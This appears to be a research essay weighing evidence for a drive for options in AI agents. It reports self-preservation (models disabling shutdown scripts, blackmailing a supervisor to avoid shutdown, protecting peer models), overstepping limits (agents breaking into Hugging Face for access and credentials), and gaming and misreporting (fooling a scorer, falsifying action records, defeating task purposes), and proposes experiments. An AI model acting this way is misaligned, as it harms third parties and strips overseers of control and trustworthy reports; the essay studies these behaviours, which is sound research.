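These results are consistent with the models trying to finish the maths. They had a task, shutdown would interrupt it, and at first nothing indicated whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. A drive for options could also explain the high rates, but only if it were weak enough for a sentence or two to overcome.

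Researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When they told the models that shutdown took precedence and that complying meant continuing to request the next task, all three stopped resisting. The models still didn't resist when told they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which is when a wish to survive should have been strongest. In another version, the shutdown message came only after the model had submitted its answers, and the models complied every time, even with the original, less explicit instructions.

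This last version is the most useful test for an option drive, because the task no longer gave the models a reason to stay on, but a strong option drive still would have. The result doesn't rule out a weak drive, which the habit of doing as the user asks could have overridden. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve, which is another reason to doubt the whole set-up.

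Unclear instructions therefore explain much of what Palisade found, but they don't make it harmless. A model that disables a script because the script would stop it finishing its work is doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and a clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. How reassuring we find the replies depends on whether we expect developers to foresee the cases that need an instruction, since a rule about shutdown wouldn't cover payroll passwords, for example.

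Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about Palisade's result. The models' resistance would have caused no harm, and this was one study of one task. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. That is true of the versions of the test that instructed models to accept shutdown, but without that instruction GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### Blackmail and solidarity

Some of these tests did not include clear instructions. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

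An agent might use blackmail to avoid being replaced so that it can finish its job. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried a version in which the models had no explicit goal and the planned replacement had the same priorities as the models. Most of the models still used blackmail. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that the replacement might not share their priorities, or that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

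This is the hardest result to explain by the task alone. It is still weak evidence for an option drive, because an agent can want to survive without wanting more options. Imitation is also a strong alternative explanation, because a secret affair, a deadline and a machine with access to the emails resemble a thriller whose next step is easy to predict. Researchers could test this by keeping the same stakes but making the scenario less like a thriller, for example by replacing the affair with a dull piece of information that could stop the shutdown just as effectively.

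Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models running. They did this more often when they knew other models were in the scenario. The article suggests that the models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about. The researchers also raise the possibility of a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent driven only by its own options would have no reason to protect another model unless it expected that model to be useful, so at least some resistance to shutdown needs another explanation.

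### Access during ordinary work

An AI agent with a strong drive for options should take extra access whenever doing so takes little effort, even when nothing threatens it. *SysAdmin* (2026), from Propensity Labs, tests this by making leading models the administrators of a realistic but isolated computer system, where they have many chances to gain more control than the job requires. The researchers looked for attempts by the models to protect themselves, act more independently, acquire resources, alter their surroundings or hide what they were doing.

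After using human-labelled cases to correct for bias, researchers estimated power-seeking rates of between 0% and about 5%, depending on the model. They detected power-seeking every time they deliberately prompted models to do it, so the low rates don't just mean that the test misses the behaviour. They more often found that some models satisfied the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, and that some resisted changes to their goals.

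This is fairly good evidence against a strong, general drive for options in the models tested. Nobody offered them options for sale, though, and an agent busy with a task may ignore options it would take if someone pointed them out.

Questionnaires give weaker evidence. InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) uses 76 written scenarios to test whether models pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios fall into six categories, including evading shutdown, copying oneself and avoiding monitoring. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adds a sentence or so to each scenario that either encourages the model to protect its ability to act or forbids deception and resistance. Another language model then judges whether the response proposes or endorses instrumental behaviour.

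Suppose that 60% of responses did so with the encouragement and 10% with the prohibition. The gap of 50 percentage points would measure the effect of the wording. The remaining 10% would be more interesting, because the instructions can't explain it. But a model that recommends avoiding monitoring in an invented scenario may just be writing a plausible answer, and it gives up nothing by recommending it.

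### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of text from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

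In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test scored them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified weakness, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. The agents were wrong about the scorer and could have got full marks by submitting what they had.

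The investigators also had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
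| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents carried out the break-in, did this sorting. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check it in detail, and they warn that the model may have described the agents too charitably.

The reasons at the top of the table are means to a high score, and they also explain why the agents went so far. The agents thought the scorer would reject what they had, so no amount of access seemed enough. An agent in that position will keep looking for more access even if it doesn't value access for its own sake. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would turn out to be connected to the programs in its task. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack.

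The agents' interest in credentials and their opportunistic exploration look more like an option drive. Many agents had no clear account of how the break-in would help them, and went along in the hope of finding something interesting. But we would also expect this from a good reasoner with an impossible task and no promising plan. Like the nurse who saves because she can't foresee her needs, such an agent has reason to collect whatever might prove useful.

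Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as a drive for their own options. Several risked ending their own runs to give the others information. Some believed they had already ruined their chances and so had little to lose, but at least one had a very large budget left and hesitated until the others persuaded it. Agents also wrote that more general capabilities would be useful to their peers. If they had a drive for options, it was partly for the group's options. Training is a simpler explanation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how training had shaped the behaviour.

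The agents also didn't think they had permission. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Such remarks are better evidence of motive than answers to an interviewer, because the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, and at least one doubted that anybody was logging it. Still, written reasoning can leave out some causes of an agent's behavior, such as habit.

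Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs. We therefore don't know whether they would have kept their access once they believed they had passed, which would have been the most informative evidence from the incident.

### Offering options that cannot help

None of these tests measures whether an agent will give something up for an option it knows is useless for its task, but two papers contain parts of such a test. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies communities of language-model agents, distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation by whether an agent takes more than it needs for short-term survival. Attacking a neighbour for food counts as self-preservation if the agent is starving, and as power-seeking if its supplies are already secure. *PropensityBench* (2025) increases the pressure on agents in steps.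 One kind of pressure is the prospect of more authority, which rises from less than 5% of an organisation to 99.9%. A test for an option drive could combine these methods by offering increasing amounts of control to an agent that needs none of it.

Suppose an agent sorts 100 invoices and earns a point for each. It sees its final score and learns that the run will end after one more action. It can now trade points for a dial with 2, 8 or 64 settings. It can turn the dial once and see the setting, but the dial affects nothing else. The three dials would give the agent 1, 3 and 6 bits of empowerment, respectively. The number of points it will trade for each dial should depend on its motives.

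| Motive | Highest price for 2, 8 and 64 settings |
|---|---|
| Means to the task | Nothing for any of them |
| Liking for having a choice at all | The same for each, say 1 point |
| Empowerment, at half a point per bit | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 points |
| Counting options, at 0.05 points each | 0.1, 0.4 and 3.2 points |

An agent might buy the dial because it doubts that the dial is useless. The researchers should fix the task in advance and run many rounds, so that the agent can learn that buying the dial achieves nothing. An agent might also buy anything it is offered. To check this, the researchers could offer a badge at the same price that gives the agent nothing to choose. Suppose agents bought the badge in 5% of runs and the dial in 10%. The researchers would need about 435 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is a small number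 of runs for an experiment with AI agents, though it would be large for one with people.

Researchers should repeat the test with passwords and administrator rights in place of the dial. An agent that gives something up for useless passwords but not for the dial probably has a habit, like the agent that collected keys. If it does so only when the offer comes in a story about a machine that wants to be free, it is probably imitating. Researchers should also compare how much an agent gives up to keep access it already has with how much it gives up to gain the same access. People seem to try harder to keep an option they are about to lose than the value of flexibility alone would justify. An agent that cares only about having options should give up the same amount in both cases.

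Researchers would have to count the purchases directly, because the text-based estimates would miss a dial that the agent bought but never turned.

If an agent did give something up for extra access, researchers could look for the origin of that preference by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses such copies of OLMo-3 to study instrumental behaviour. Finding the preference before the model had trained on any rewarded task would suggest that it came from human text, while finding it only afterwards would suggest that it came from the rewards. In the second case, researchers could retrain the model on tasks where extra access never helps and see whether the preference still develops.
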